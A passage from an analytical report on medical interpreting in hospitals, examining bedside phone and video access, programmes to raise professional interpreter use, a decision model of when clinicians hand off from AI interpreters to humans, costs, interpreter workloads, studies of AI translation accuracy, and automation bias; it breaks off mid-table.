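For *Long Overdue* (2023), Garcia, Mutha and colleagues held focus groups with 14 nurses and 20 residents two years after the hospital-wide installation. One nurse called the phones long overdue. A doctor was amazed to be able to reach a Toishanese interpreter at three in the morning. One nurse now used the phone for conversations of a minute or two. Another said "that phone's coming out" if a patient seemed to have chest pain, and that she no longer waited for the patient's mother or for a Spanish-speaking care assistant to come back from lunch.

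The phone also worked as a reminder. A nurse said that seeing it in the room prompted her to use it, or to book an in-person interpreter if she had more to teach than she could manage by phone. A phone on the bedside table could at least remind the residents in *Getting By* who never considered calling an interpreter when a relative was present.

Doctors still had other reasons to skip interpreters. One resident never used the phone on pre-rounds, the quick visits to each patient before the senior doctor arrives. The resident relied on vital signs and test results and planned to come back later. In the earlier survey on the medicine floor, the share of doctors who reported using a professional interpreter before rounds rose from 48% to 67% when the bedside phones arrived, but a third still did not.

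Connections were occasionally slow, mainly in the early morning, at weekends and for less common languages. Clinicians told Garcia and colleagues that these delays put them off using the phone later. One doctor compared waiting for an answer to a lottery. So a few slow connections may reduce later use of a service that is usually fast, even for languages with plenty of interpreters.

Interpreted conversations could also take too long. When one nurse wanted to ask a single question, patients were so pleased to speak to someone in their own language that they began telling their life story, and she didn't know how to hang up. It may well have been the patient's first proper conversation that day, but the time it took could make a nurse with five other patients to see less willing to use an interpreter again.

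Patients rarely started a call themselves. In one case, a nurse coming on shift heard that her patient had been fine all night, but through the interpreter phone the patient told her about hours of nausea and pain. Asked why they hadn't requested an interpreter, the patient said, "I didn't know you had it." The phone had been in the room, but nobody had explained it to the patient.

Some conversations don't suit a phone. Patients with hearing loss, confusion or weak hands struggled with the receiver. When several relatives asked questions at once, the interpreter couldn't tell who was speaking. An AI interpreter on a tablet may well have the same trouble, and a human interpreter joining through the same microphone would then have it too.

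### Video, and the problem of counting

Video avoids some of these problems and can shorten the wait. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, summarises an evaluation of 165 video carts in two clinics and an emergency department. The average wait for an interpreter fell from 60 minutes to 5. Use of phone interpreters also fell, so some of the 50,611 video encounters replaced phone interpreting rather than help from relatives or no interpreter at all.

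In *Factors influencing the use of video interpretation compared to in-person interpretation* (Feiring and Westdahl, 2020), staff at an Austrian hospital said video had eased problems with availability and time. They could also turn off the picture to protect a patient's identity, for instance after domestic violence. But some found video impersonal or were unsure how to work the equipment. The hospital also paid in 15-minute blocks, which makes a two-minute question look expensive.

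Gutman and colleagues' review includes several other projects that improved access along with other things.

| US setting | Easier access | Other changes | What the study counted | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | Speakerphones in patient rooms, faster internet | Teaching, icon on patient list | Notes that mention a professional | 15.5% to 29.6% |
| Paediatric emergency department | Video in every room, Spanish interpreter on site at busy times | Teaching, scripted questions, usage figures shown to staff | Visits with at least one professional, from interpreting records | 53% to 82% |
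| Another paediatric emergency department | Three video devices instead of one | Teaching, language check on arrival | Patients who said they always had a professional | 54%, no change |
| The same department | The same | The same | Notes that mention a professional | 20% to 32% |
| Children's ward | Phone at the bedside | Teaching, standard phrase for notes, brochures for patients | Notes that mention a professional | 0% to 59% |
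| Primary care clinic | Video interpreting | Tests of clinicians' Spanish | Patients who said they had a professional | 57.4% to 65.9% |

Increases in the interpreter use recorded in medical notes are the least convincing evidence of greater use, because a standard phrase makes it easier to record a call that would have happened anyway. In the department with three video devices, more notes mentioned a professional interpreter, but patients reported no change. A 2026 review, *Understanding how language barriers in the paediatric emergency care setting influences safety*, describes a project after which staff recorded whether they had used an interpreter in 76% of visits, up from 10%, but used phone interpreters in only 18.6%.

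The primary care result is modest but more trustworthy, since it comes from patients and from one of the six projects at low risk of bias. *Language Access Systems Improvement Initiative*, a 2024 study led by Karliner, found that patients and clinicians both liked the video service, but about a third of visits where the clinician was not fluent in the patient's language still had no professional interpreter. Use was lowest where the clinician spoke some of the language.

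### Reminders without a shorter route

A programme in Bern encouraged staff to use interpreters without making interpreters easier to reach. The children's emergency department at the university hospital already had phone interpreters around the clock, free to families. *The use of intercultural interpreter services at a pediatric emergency department* (Buser, Gessler and colleagues, 2022) describes how the programme added an online course, a two-hour training session, reminders in the weekly news and a language check at triage. If a parent couldn't answer the screening questions, the triage nurse wrote "Interpreter-yes" in the record, and the doctor or nurse in charge was supposed to book an interpreter online.

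Before the programme, 14 of 127 families with limited German, French or English got a professional interpreter (11.0%). Afterwards, 20 of 135 did (14.8%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few families, the true rise could have been about ten percentage points, but even then nearly four in five families would have had no professional interpreter. Use rose during the programme and then fell back.

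The second count happened to fall when an unusual number of patients came in, and only 62% of the staff had done either form of training. But the families' answers suggest there was plenty of unmet need. Of those who went without an interpreter, 54% said they would have liked one. Only about a quarter of all the families interviewed knew they could have one for free. In the cases where a friend or relative interpreted and Buser and colleagues knew the interpreter's age, nearly half the interpreters were children.

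More precise reminders did no better at the Mayo Clinic in Rochester. In *Improving In-person Interpreter Utilization in Complex Care*, Barwise, Strechen and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to identify patients with complex illnesses who preferred a language other than English. The language service then messaged each patient's nurse to recommend an in-person interpreter and explain how to get one. In a randomised trial of 35 units and 1,421 admissions, the messages made almost no difference to how soon patients saw an interpreter. The hazard ratio was 1.02, where 1 means no difference, with a plausible range from 0.81 to 1.29. As in Bern, the nurse knew who needed an interpreter but still had to arrange one.

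Neither hospital tested a prompt that immediately connects the clinician to an interpreter, so such a prompt might still work. But the results count against the idea that clinicians mainly need to be told to use an interpreter.

The mVOCAL trial directly compares teaching with easier access. *A sequential, multiple assignment randomized trial comparing web-based education to mobile video* (Lion, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan to randomly assign 55 primary care clinicians to online lessons or to video interpreting on their own phones and tablets. Earlier projects had mostly used shared devices, which someone has to find first. After nine months, the third of clinicians in each group who used interpreters most would continue as before. The rest would be randomly assigned either to continue as before or to receive the other measure as well. In the last phase, everyone would have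 both measures, and the researchers would track which clinicians took up the one they had previously lacked.

The main outcome is the share of visits with a matching interpreter invoice, which clinicians can't raise just by writing better notes. BiotechHunter's *Mobile Video Interpretation to Optimize Communication Across Language Barriers*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists November 2025 as the end of the main data collection and August 2026 as the end of the study. The results do not appear to be out as of December 2026.

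### From the bedside phone to the handoff button

A nurse using an AI interpreter is already holding the tablet, so a button on it that hands off to a human interpreter is closer than any bedside phone and should make handoffs more likely. When the phones on the medicine floor were moved away from the beds, calls fell by a quarter, although dozens of phones remained nearby. A hospital can likewise expect to lose some handoffs if staff have to open a separate app, dial a number or log in again to reach a human interpreter.

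A fast button for reaching a human interpreter would still leave most of the problems that clinicians described in the focus groups. Residents on pre-rounds would be just as short of time. A nurse who has waited a long time for a Haitian Creole interpreter might be reluctant to press the button for the next patient, who speaks Spanish. Patients would need to be told about the button in their own language before the conversation starts, which the AI could do reliably with a recorded message. Seeing the bedside phone reminded staff only of professional interpreters, whereas seeing a tablet that is already translating mostly reminds them that they have some kind of interpreter.

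On the medicine floor, calls for Spanish interpreters fell by half after the remodel. If Karliner and colleagues are right, this was because many clinicians could partly manage in Spanish without help. An AI interpreter would let them do the same in every language it covers.

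## How does a cheap automatic option change the decision to call a person?

An AI interpreter can reduce calls to professional interpreters even if the professionals remain as good and as easy to reach as before. A clinician who skips the call no longer has to rely on a relative or a few words of Spanish, because the AI is already translating fluently. A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how this better fallback changes the decision.

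### A model of the decision

Let e0 be the clinician's estimate of the chance of a serious misunderstanding without a professional interpreter, and e1 the chance with one. Let L be the harm from such a misunderstanding, measured in the minutes the clinician would spend to avoid it. The clinician calls a professional when

(e0 − e1) × L > the cost of calling, in minutes.

Suppose L is 200 minutes, e1 is 2%, and a call takes 8 minutes, including the wait and the time to explain the case. If a relative is interpreting and the clinician puts the chance of a serious misunderstanding at 10%, calling is worth (10% − 2%) × 200 = 16 minutes. That is twice as long as the call takes, so the clinician calls. If an AI is interpreting and the clinician puts the chance at 4%, calling is worth only 4 minutes, so the clinician continues with the AI.

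Now suppose the AI really fails 8% of the time. Calling would have been worth 12 minutes, so skipping the call was a mistake. The AI is better than the relative, but it has still made this conversation riskier. If only the relative had been available, the clinician would have called a professional, and the risk would have been 2% instead of 8%.

| Who interprets if the clinician doesn't call | Chance of a serious misunderstanding | Value of calling | Worth an 8-minute call? | Worth a 3-minute call? |
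|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | 10% | 16 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| AI, as the clinician believes it to be | 4% | 4 minutes | No | Yes |
| AI, as it really is | 8% | 12 minutes | Yes | Yes |

If a call takes only 3 minutes, the clinician makes it again, even though they still trust the AI too much. A quick handoff therefore protects against some overconfidence, but a clinician who believed the AI failed 3% of the time would think the call was worth only 2 minutes and would still skip it.

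In the model, the calls that would disappear are those where L is between 100 and 400 minutes. With a relative as the fallback, an 8-minute call is worth making whenever L is above 100. With an AI that the clinician believes fails 4% of the time, L has to be above 400. Clinicians who put the harm at 1,000 minutes for chest pain would still call, and those who put it at 50 for a routine painkiller would not have called even without the AI.

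Skipping the call can make sense for the clinician. If the AI really does fail only 4% of the time, skipping saves the clinician 8 minutes and adds a risk that the clinician values at 4 minutes. But it also doubles the patient's risk from 2% to 4%, and the patient bears any harm. A patient who thought avoiding a serious misunderstanding was worth 500 minutes of the clinician's time would want the call, because it would then be worth 10 minutes, more than the 8 it takes.

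The AI helps other patients, who had no professional before. In the earlier clinic example, professionals took part in 40 of 100 weekly encounters before AI and 25 afterwards, when the AI handled 70 alone and relatives interpreted in the other 5. If everyone without a professional or an AI faces the 10% risk, the clinic could expect 6.8 serious misunderstandings a week before AI. Afterwards it could expect 6.6 if the AI fails 8% of the time, or 3.8 if it fails 4% of the time. At 8%, the total hardly changes, but the risk quadruples for the 15 patients who lost a professional and falls slightly for the 55 who never had one.

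### What the model leaves out

The model's biggest omission is habit. The residents who never thought of calling an interpreter when a relative was present weren't weighing pros and cons. For them, the AI would mostly replace the relative, so it wouldn't reduce their calls to interpreters. Other clinicians do seem to decide roughly as the model assumes. In Molina and colleagues' choice experiment, the features that mattered most were the patient's English and a relative's presence, which affect e0 in the model, and the complexity of the encounter, which affects L.

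The model also includes only one decision about whether to call, made at the start. If a nurse calls after three minutes of asking questions through the AI, repeating them for an interpreter who heard none of it increases the time the call takes from 8 minutes to 11. But something the patient said in those three minutes may also have raised L a great deal.

A clinician who has had fifty conversations through the AI with no visible trouble will probably lower their estimate of how often it fails. But if 8% of conversations go seriously wrong, about four of those fifty would have, perhaps without the clinician noticing.

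Liability has the opposite effect. Haynes quotes a clinician at Aliados Health, a network of Californian health centres that is writing rules before it adopts AI translation: "If you sign it, it's your responsibility." A clinician who expects to be blamed for a misunderstanding has a higher L, closer to the patient's.

Clinicians already have free translation apps on their phones, so a hospital can't avoid the problem by not buying an AI interpreter. In *8 Requirements for AI Medical Interpreting*, a 2026 Boostlingo post on Fierce Healthcare, the company's Julie Mills describes a nurse with one question who can either look for the interpreter cart or open Google Translate. She says clinicians "default to whatever is simplest". Boostlingo sells both AI and human interpreting, but her example fits what clinicians themselves have said about convenience. If the free app is worse than a purpose-built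 medical tool, buying the tool could make patients safer even if it replaces a few calls to human interpreters.

### Who pays for a professional

The model counts only the clinician's minutes because money matters mainly to the hospital. Haynes puts the typical price of phone interpreting in Californian health care contracts at about $2 to $5 a minute, and video usually costs more. On-site interpreters charge by the hour, often with a minimum booking. The rate depends on the language, the interpreter's credentials and how much the customer buys.

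Large buyers can pay much less than individuals. Some public bodies pay LanguageLine $0.69 to $1.07 a minute for audio interpreting and $1.35 to $2.16 for video, according to contracts that the Communications Workers of America obtained (*LanguageLine Interpreters Speak Out*, 2025). The union is trying to organise the company's interpreters. An individual who books a video interpreter from LanguageLine pays $4.95 a minute.

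US health systems cannot charge patients for interpreters. In California, health plans reimburse providers for interpreting during visits by patients on Medi-Cal, the state's public insurance programme. The plans also pay for interpreting in their own call centres, so they too have reasons to want a cheaper service. Jeffrey Miller, director of health equity at the Health Plan of San Joaquin, one of these plans, told Haynes that if cost and speed become the focus with AI, "quality will not have enough of a voice."

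Hospital staff know that interpreters are expensive, but this doesn't seem to stop them from calling when they think they need one. In Feiring and Westdahl's interviews at an Austrian and a Norwegian hospital, a nurse said, "If we need it, we use it." But a medical secretary ordered an interpreter only when the staff really had to have one. One manager refused to skip interpreters to save money, because a patient who has to come back also costs money.

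Heldenberg, in *Why We're Ending Per-Minute Pricing in Medical Interpretation* (2026), quotes an account of staff who phone an interpreter for the start of a visit, hang up because the service charges by the minute, and finish the examination alone. Heldenberg chose the account to sell a subscription, but the problem is plausible for a small practice that pays its own bills and may have a tight budget.

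In a hospital, cost probably affects the use of interpreters more through managers' purchasing and staffing decisions than through clinicians' decisions about individual calls. Managers choose which interpreter opens first on the tablet, how many staff interpreters to employ, and whether to replace those who leave. In a 2026 survey of 123 people in health care by Fierce Healthcare and Boostlingo, respondents named cost as their biggest challenge in providing language services. Managers may therefore be keener than clinicians to move encounters to AI. But 59.3% of respondents cited a lack of confidence that AI works correctly in real conversations as a barrier to adopting it.

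### What AI interpreting costs

*Translation Latency and Estimated cost per 10-minute conversation* estimates that LingualAI, the application developed in Houston, costs 3 to 4 cents to run for a ten-minute conversation. A conversation of the same length cost $6.90 with a phone interpreter and $10.60 with a video interpreter, according to invoices from June 2025.

The estimate is too low to be a market price. It includes the cost of text sent to the language model but lists no charge for the text that comes back, speech recognition, the synthetic voice, developers, technical support or human backup. Even at ten times the estimate, the running cost would be about 40 cents, or roughly 6% of the phone bill.

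Commercial services charge far more than that. No Barrier's *AI vs Human Medical Interpreters* claims that human interpreters cost $1 to $3 a minute and that AI costs 50% to 70% less, which would put AI at between 30 cents and $1.50 a minute. A hospital that already pays 69 cents a minute for a phone interpreter might save more than half or pay about twice as much.

Haynes repeats the 50% to 70% figure, but her source is also No Barrier. The company has given inconsistent figures, promising savings of 30% to 50% on a product page updated in October 2026 and up to 70% in Heldenberg's post the following month.

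In another post, No Barrier estimates savings for Akron Children's Hospital, which used 60,000 minutes of human interpreting a month in 2022. At an assumed $1 a minute, that would cost $720,000 a year. No Barrier then assumes that AI would cut the cost by 60%, saving $432,000. It applies this cut to every minute, although the hospital needed 250 languages. If AI took over only 70% of the minutes, the saving would be about $302,000.

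Savings also shrink if staff use interpreters more often, though that increase is one of the main benefits AI could bring. Suppose a hospital buys 60,000 professional minutes a month at $1 each, then adds an AI at 40 cents a minute. Professional minutes fall by half, but the AI handles 90,000 minutes because staff now use it in conversations that used to have no interpreter. The monthly bill rises from $60,000 to $66,000. Many more patients have some kind of interpreter, but a manager who expected savings would probably try to cut the remaining professional minutes, which cost two and a half times as much as AI minutes.

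A flat fee for AI interpreting widens the cost gap between continuing with AI and calling a person. No Barrier charges a fixed fee for all languages. Heldenberg, in *Per-Minute vs. Predictable Pricing* (2026), argues that per-minute billing leaves the hospital to absorb the cost of busy months, such as during a flu surge. That is a fair point, and a practice on a flat fee would have no reason to end a call halfway through a visit. But once a hospital has paid the fee, an extra minute of AI costs nothing, while an extra minute from a separate human service still costs at least 69 cents. If the fee includes human backup, the hospital has no financial reason to discourage handoffs, but the seller does, because it pays for the interpreter.

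### When fewer calls mean longer waits

Displacement could also make professional interpreters harder to reach. If clinicians call less often, a hospital or interpreting company may employ fewer interpreters. Clinicians who still call may then wait longer, and some will stop calling.

Suppose ten interpreters answer calls that last ten minutes on average, and on average eight of them are busy. If calls arrive at random and nobody hangs up, standard queueing theory gives a mean wait of about 2.0 minutes. This is the chance that all ten are busy (41%) times the average call length (10 minutes), divided by the average number of free interpreters (2).

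If calls fall by half and the hospital keeps five interpreters, an average of four are busy. Each interpreter works as hard as before, but the mean wait rises to about 5.5 minutes because a smaller team has fewer people free when several calls arrive together. On average only one of the five is free, and all five are busy 55% of the time.

If explaining the case adds a minute, a call takes the clinician 3.0 minutes with ten interpreters and 6.5 with five. A clinician willing to spend up to 4 minutes on the call would make it with ten interpreters but not with five. The number of calls would then fall again, and the hospital might cut the team further.

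| Interpreters | Busy on average | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2.0 minutes |
| 5 | 4 | 5.5 minutes |
| 6 | 4 | 1.4 minutes |
| 10 | 4 | About a second |
| 10 | 9 | 6.7 minutes |
| 100 | 80 | Under a second |

This spiral depends on how many interpreters the hospital cuts. If it keeps all ten while calls halve, the wait almost disappears for the clinicians who still call. If it keeps six instead of five, the wait falls to 1.4 minutes, which is shorter than it was originally, but the hospital pays about 20% more in wages per call because its interpreters spend more time waiting for calls.

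This worry applies less to large remote companies because they pool calls from many hospitals. With 100 interpreters and 80 busy, the mean wait is under a second. If a company lost half its calls and half its interpreters, the mean wait would still be only a few seconds. Mergers are also making the pools larger. Propio, one of the biggest US interpreting companies, has bought several others, including CyraCom and Telelanguage, and Haynes reports that it is moving towards a single platform. The spiral is therefore unlikely to get far for Spanish phone interpreting.

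Pooling helps much less if a company has only five interpreters of a language. Haynes reports that the Health Plan of San Joaquin already finds it hard to maintain coverage for less common languages, because demand can jump when a few members need a lot of care, then fall again. But AI often doesn't cover these languages, so it will displace fewer calls in them.

On-site teams are more exposed because an interpreter has to be in the building. Center for Health Journalism's *Spanish Interpreters in San Francisco Juggle Heavy Work Loads* describes a team at the University of California, San Francisco, that has shrunk because the university did not replace interpreters who retired. Many requests go unanswered, and one interpreter sometimes arrives at an appointment to find the doctor surprised that anybody came. The article doesn't attribute this to AI, but doctors who expect nobody to come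 have little reason to request an interpreter.

Price competition can lengthen waits even if the number of calls stays the same. AMN Healthcare, another large supplier of interpreters to hospitals, took in $69 million from language services in the first quarter of 2026, down 8% from a year earlier. The company blamed pricing pressure for part of a fall in its profit margin, according to Barchart's *AMN Healthcare Services Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*. It has been introducing service tiers that use more interpreters abroad and, in some cases, "more accommodating service-level agreements". Such agreements set standards such as how fast an interpreter must answer, so the cheaper tiers may well allow longer waits. AMN was already testing the tiers with several clients when it reported its fourth-quarter 2025 results, according to AllMind AI's *AMN Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. Neither account separates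 the price pressure caused by AI from that caused by other human services.

### Interpreters' jobs and pay

The number of interpreter and translator jobs in the US fell by nearly 6% in two years, from about 78,300 in 2023 to 73,900 in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*, and the trade publication Slator reported the bureau's 2023 figure. The bureau expects the number of jobs to grow by 2% between 2025 and 2035, compared with 3% for all occupations.

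Nearly all of the decline seems to have been among the self-employed, who made up 32% of the total in 2023 (about 25,000 people) and 28% in 2025 (about 21,000). The share working in hospitals was 6% in 2023 and 7% in 2025, which shows no sign of a fall, though rounding hides small changes. The figures also combine interpreters with translators, and the bureau's only mention of AI is that it makes translators and localisation specialists more efficient. The figures are therefore weak evidence that AI is displacing medical interpreters.

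Median pay barely changed, from $59,940 in 2024 to $60,170 in 2025, after rising 5% the year before. The median in hospitals was $63,000. These figures exclude the self-employed, who may have lost the most work.

Pay at LanguageLine appears to be much lower. The 117 interpreters who answered the Communications Workers of America's survey in the summer of 2025 earned an average of $20.19 an hour. The union calculates that this is 40% of what the company charges for audio interpreting, but that is true only if clients pay for every minute of an interpreter's shift. If interpreters were on calls 80% of the time, the share would be about half.

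Some LanguageLine interpreters also lost hours. Michigan Public's *How algorithms wreaked havoc with these workers' schedules and cut their pay* (2026), a report by the US public radio network NPR, describes Yves Valerus, a Haitian Creole interpreter whose income from the company fell 18% between 2024 and 2025. Tax forms from other interpreters showed falls of 5% to 34%, though one part-time worker's pay did not fall. The company attributed the cuts to lower demand and new federal policies. It was only piloting AI, for routine tasks that it said its interpreters "rarely handle", and called this "market expansion". The company has an interest in playing down AI's effect, but a pilot alone could hardly have caused such a large drop in hours.

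Demand for LanguageLine's services then recovered. In its *2026 first half results* (2026), LanguageLine's parent company, Teleperformance, reported a consistent increase in the minutes LanguageLine billed over the second quarter. This is some evidence against a collapse in the use of human interpreters, but LanguageLine was also gaining market share, so its minutes could have risen while the whole market shrank. It is also unclear from the results whether the billed minutes include those handled by AI.

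AI has affected these interpreters more directly through their schedules. In 2025 LanguageLine introduced NiCE software that uses AI to forecast calls and set shifts. Interpreters told NPR they used to have a minute or two between calls and now have 15 seconds. For *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI*, Thompson (2026) interviewed half a dozen LanguageLine interpreters and concluded that AI was eroding the quality of their work more than eliminating it. A Russian-language interpreter said that after a day at this pace "your brain is so fried that you make mistakes."

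The union's survey supports this. Of the respondents, 83% said the company's rules on keeping to schedule harmed their interpreting at least some of the time, and 40% had interpreted for people with medical issues without training in medical terminology. Respondents made up only 3.3% of the company's roughly 3,400 interpreters, and the union recruited them through online advertisements and workers' own networks, so unhappy interpreters were probably more likely to take part. Still, 56% had been with the company for two years or less, and 74% planned to look for another job within a year. If many of them leave, the company will lose experienced interpreters even if the total number holds steady.

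Tight schedules can also make callers wait. If ten interpreters are busy 90% of the time instead of 80%, the average wait rises from 2.0 minutes to 6.7. A company as large as LanguageLine can avoid most of this extra wait for Spanish, but perhaps not for a language with only ten interpreters on shift.

Exhausted interpreters also make a call less valuable. Suppose long shifts and poor training raised the chance of a serious misunderstanding with a professional interpreter from 2% to 5%. If the AI's actual failure rate is 8%, the benefit of a call would fall from 12 minutes to 6, which is less than the 8 minutes the call takes. Clinicians would then be right to skip it, even though the AI had not improved.

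## Can a clinician tell when the machine interpreter has failed?

A doctor who speaks no Spanish understands only their own English question and the English answer that follows some seconds later. If they trust an AI interpreter too much, they may not notice the failures that would lead them to trust it less. The option to switch to a human interpreter does little when nobody in the room can detect a mistake, so it matters how often AI interpreters make such mistakes and what signs might reveal them.

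### Scripted visits in Spanish

To test LingualAI, Singh and colleagues wrote scripts for three visits to an ear, nose and throat clinic and had native speakers record the 33 lines. LingualAI and two certified medical interpreters translated all the clinician's lines into Spanish and all the patient's lines into English. Nine bilingual clinicians then rated the recordings from 1 to 5. Nobody told them which recordings came from the software, though the synthetic voice may have revealed it.

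The team decided in advance that LingualAI would pass on a quality if its average rating was reliably less than 0.30 points below the interpreters' rating. It passed on three of the twelve qualities: terminology (4.75 against 4.81), meaning (4.70 against 4.82) and completeness (4.73 against 4.87). It failed on the other nine, including clarity, grammar and cultural appropriateness. The largest gap was in fluency (3.72 against 4.86).

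An average can hide the most serious errors. A translator who scored 5 on 32 lines and 1 on a line about a drug dose would average 4.88 for meaning, which is higher than the certified interpreters' average. The raters agreed only modestly, and only four of them finished the third script. The same university built and tested LingualAI, using clean recordings without interruptions or beeping monitors. These results are good evidence that the software can convey the meaning of clear Spanish sentences, but they give little indication of how often it makes a dangerous mistake.

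### Real speech in six languages

*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) compared the app with trained interpreters on 14 passages of doctors' speech from recordings of outpatient visits. The passages averaged 79 words, with every "um" included. An investigator read them into the voice mode of Google Translate on an iPhone, while the interpreters worked from the original recordings. Professional translators then translated all the results back into English, and a clinician who didn't know which came from the app judged whether the differences mattered clinically.

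The app made a clinically significant error in 28 of 84 passages (33.3%), compared with 4 of 84 (4.8%) for the interpreters. The table shows how many of the 14 passages in each language had such an error.

| Language | Google Translate | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |

In one passage, a doctor told a patient to do something every morning, even without a headache. After translation, the instruction became "If you don't have a headache every morning." A patient could easily nod at that, and the doctor might not notice the error.

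These figures are rough. With 2 errors in 14 passages, the true rate for Spanish could be anywhere from about 2% to 43%. The clinician was supposed to review only passages with a language error, yet the paper reports more clinical errors than language errors in Burmese and Swahili and doesn't explain why. The investigator reread the doctors' words and no patient replied, so this was not a live conversation. The tool tested was Google Translate, a free general-purpose app, while hospitals are buying products designed for medicine. Feinberg has also written about building a workforce of interpreters for less common languages, so she may have a stake in their value.

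The two studies measure different things, so their results are closer than they look. A 79-word passage holds about five sentences. If each sentence had a 3% chance of a clinically significant error, about 14% of passages would contain at least one, which is the rate Feinberg and colleagues found for Spanish. Over ten such passages, the chance of at least one error would be nearly 80%, assuming errors are independent. A system that translates 97% of sentences safely can therefore still make a clinically significant error in most long visits.

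### The choice of model

Some AI systems do much better than Google Translate on messy speech. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* (Chao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 20 heart and lung consultations at a hospital in Taiwan. The researchers typed the transcripts into Google Translate and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and read them aloud to UD Talk, a Japanese captioning app. Eight professional medical interpreters rated the accuracy of 40 exchanges from 0 to 5. The median was 5 for GPT-4o and 2 for each of the others.

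In one consultation, a relative said the patient's kidney readings were very bad. Google Translate and UD Talk both produced a phrase about the index finger of the kidney, because the Chinese word for a reading begins with the character for "finger". GPT-4o conveyed the intended meaning.

An investigator picked the 40 exchanges out of 2,450, so the typical difference may be smaller. No human interpreter translated them for comparison, and GPT-4o was given typed transcripts, so speech recognition errors couldn't affect its translations. Still, a gap of three points on a six-point scale suggests that results for Google Translate don't apply to every AI interpreter. It also suggests that BIG may be losing some accuracy by keeping large language models out of the core of its pipeline.

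### Where AI matches professionals

The best evidence that AI can equal a professional comes from written Spanish. *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* (Briva-Iglesias, 2026), a review, describes a study in which GPT-4o translated personalised instructions for child patients about as well as professional translators did. In another study, of discharge instructions in four languages, AI was no worse than professionals at conveying meaning in Spanish, and its errors were no more severe, but it did worse than they did in Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. When a person corrected the AI's draft, the result was as good as a professional translation or better, and took much less time.

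Translation accuracy varies even among widely spoken languages. *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 and Google Translate got more than 90% of sentences right in Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, also widely spoken, GPT-4 got about 89% right and Google Translate about 80%, and up to 6% of the sets of instructions contained a potentially harmful error. The likely reason was the clinicians' long, complicated sentences.

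There is some evidence that machines can match human interpreters in speech, though it is weaker. LingualAI performed comparably to human interpreters on terminology and meaning, but a 2023 test cited by Singh and colleagues found none of three commercial apps suitable for safe two-way conversation with patients. In Amharic, Google Translate made language errors in 6 of Feinberg and colleagues' 14 passages, and the human interpreter made them in 9. That was only one interpreter, with a four-week training course, but some patients do get interpreters with similar training. GPT-4o is also an old model, and its successors probably translate better.

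Briva-Iglesias thinks the research on speech is still too limited to support confident claims. A review that Kokorelias and colleagues cite found more errors in translation into English, which clinicians rely on to understand patients, than in translation from English. LingualAI's ratings for meaning were good in both directions, so this may be less of a problem for Spanish.

A good system may already make few serious errors in routine Spanish. That is better for patients, but it gives clinicians less practice at spotting the errors that remain.

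### Why clinicians stop checking

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines two kinds of error that automation bias leads to in clinical work. A commission error is following wrong output despite evidence against it, as when a nurse writes down the tablet's translation, "discomfort", while the patient is clutching his chest. An omission error is failing to act because the software gave no prompt, as when a nurse doesn't call an interpreter because the tablet showed no warning.

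A nurse can miss an interpreting error without being lazy. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises an influential account by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained automation bias by how people divide their attention. A nurse has a patient to watch, notes to write and a drip to adjust, and monitoring a tablet that nearly always works takes attention away from those tasks.

Rare errors make this worse because clinicians learn from the failures they notice. A clinician who notices only one of four serious failures in fifty conversations may conclude that the AI fails 2% of the time. That rate is no worse than the professional interpreter's in the earlier model, so the clinician would see no benefit in calling a professional.

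Fluent speech removes one clue that a translation may be wrong. People lose trust in a translation more readily when it reads awkwardly than when its meaning is wrong, according to research reviewed in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025). LingualAI's ratings fit this pattern. The bilingual clinicians rated its meaning only 0.12 points below the interpreters', but their confidence in using it 0.60 points below. Better synthetic voices will probably raise trust in such systems even if the translations stay the same. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent AI text increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

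People also work around translation errors without realising it. Carpuat and colleagues describe users who guess from context what a garbled message meant, and users who blame the other person for the software's mistakes. A doctor who gets an odd answer might therefore decide that the patient is confused and see no reason to call a human interpreter.

Clinicians do sometimes sense that communication has gone badly. Feinberg and colleagues cite research on speech translation in live consultations, where health professionals said they had achieved their goals in over 80% of visits but were satisfied with the communication in only 54%. Many apparently thought they had achieved their goals even when they felt the conversation had gone badly.

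### Sixty-five doctors and a language they couldn't read

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with written translations, gives the most direct evidence on whether doctors can spot errors in a language they don't know. The researchers recruited 65 doctors who knew no Chinese. They took 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, favouring ones likely to cause trouble, and translated them into Chinese with Google Translate. Three bilingual doctors judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate. Nine carried at least a moderate clinical risk, and one was life-threatening.

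The participants first saw each English sentence with only its Chinese translation. They said whether they would give the translation to a patient and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then judged the same sentences again with one of two aids, chosen at random. Thirty doctors got a quality estimate, a label from software that predicts how well a translation preserves the meaning. The other 35 got a back-translation, also by Google.

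Mehandru and colleagues scored each doctor by adding their confidence when they were right and subtracting it when they were wrong. The score runs from −100% to 100%, and someone who guesses at random should end up near zero.

Without an aid, the two groups averaged 11.2 and 7.9. A doctor who always gave a confidence of 3 would score 10 by being right about 58% of the time, so the doctors did little better than chance. This is unsurprising, because they could judge only by how hard the English looked to translate.

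The quality estimate raised its group's average from 11.2 to 19.6. At the same middling confidence, an average of 19.6 corresponds to being right about two-thirds of the time. The labels correctly indicated whether a translation was adequate 66% of the time, so doctors could have done about as well by following them. Back-translation raised its group's average only slightly, from 7.9 to 8.6.

But back-translation was far better at exposing dangerous errors. The table gives the share of doctors who correctly rejected some of the bad translations.

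| What the English said | Risk of the Chinese translation | With back-translation | With quality estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
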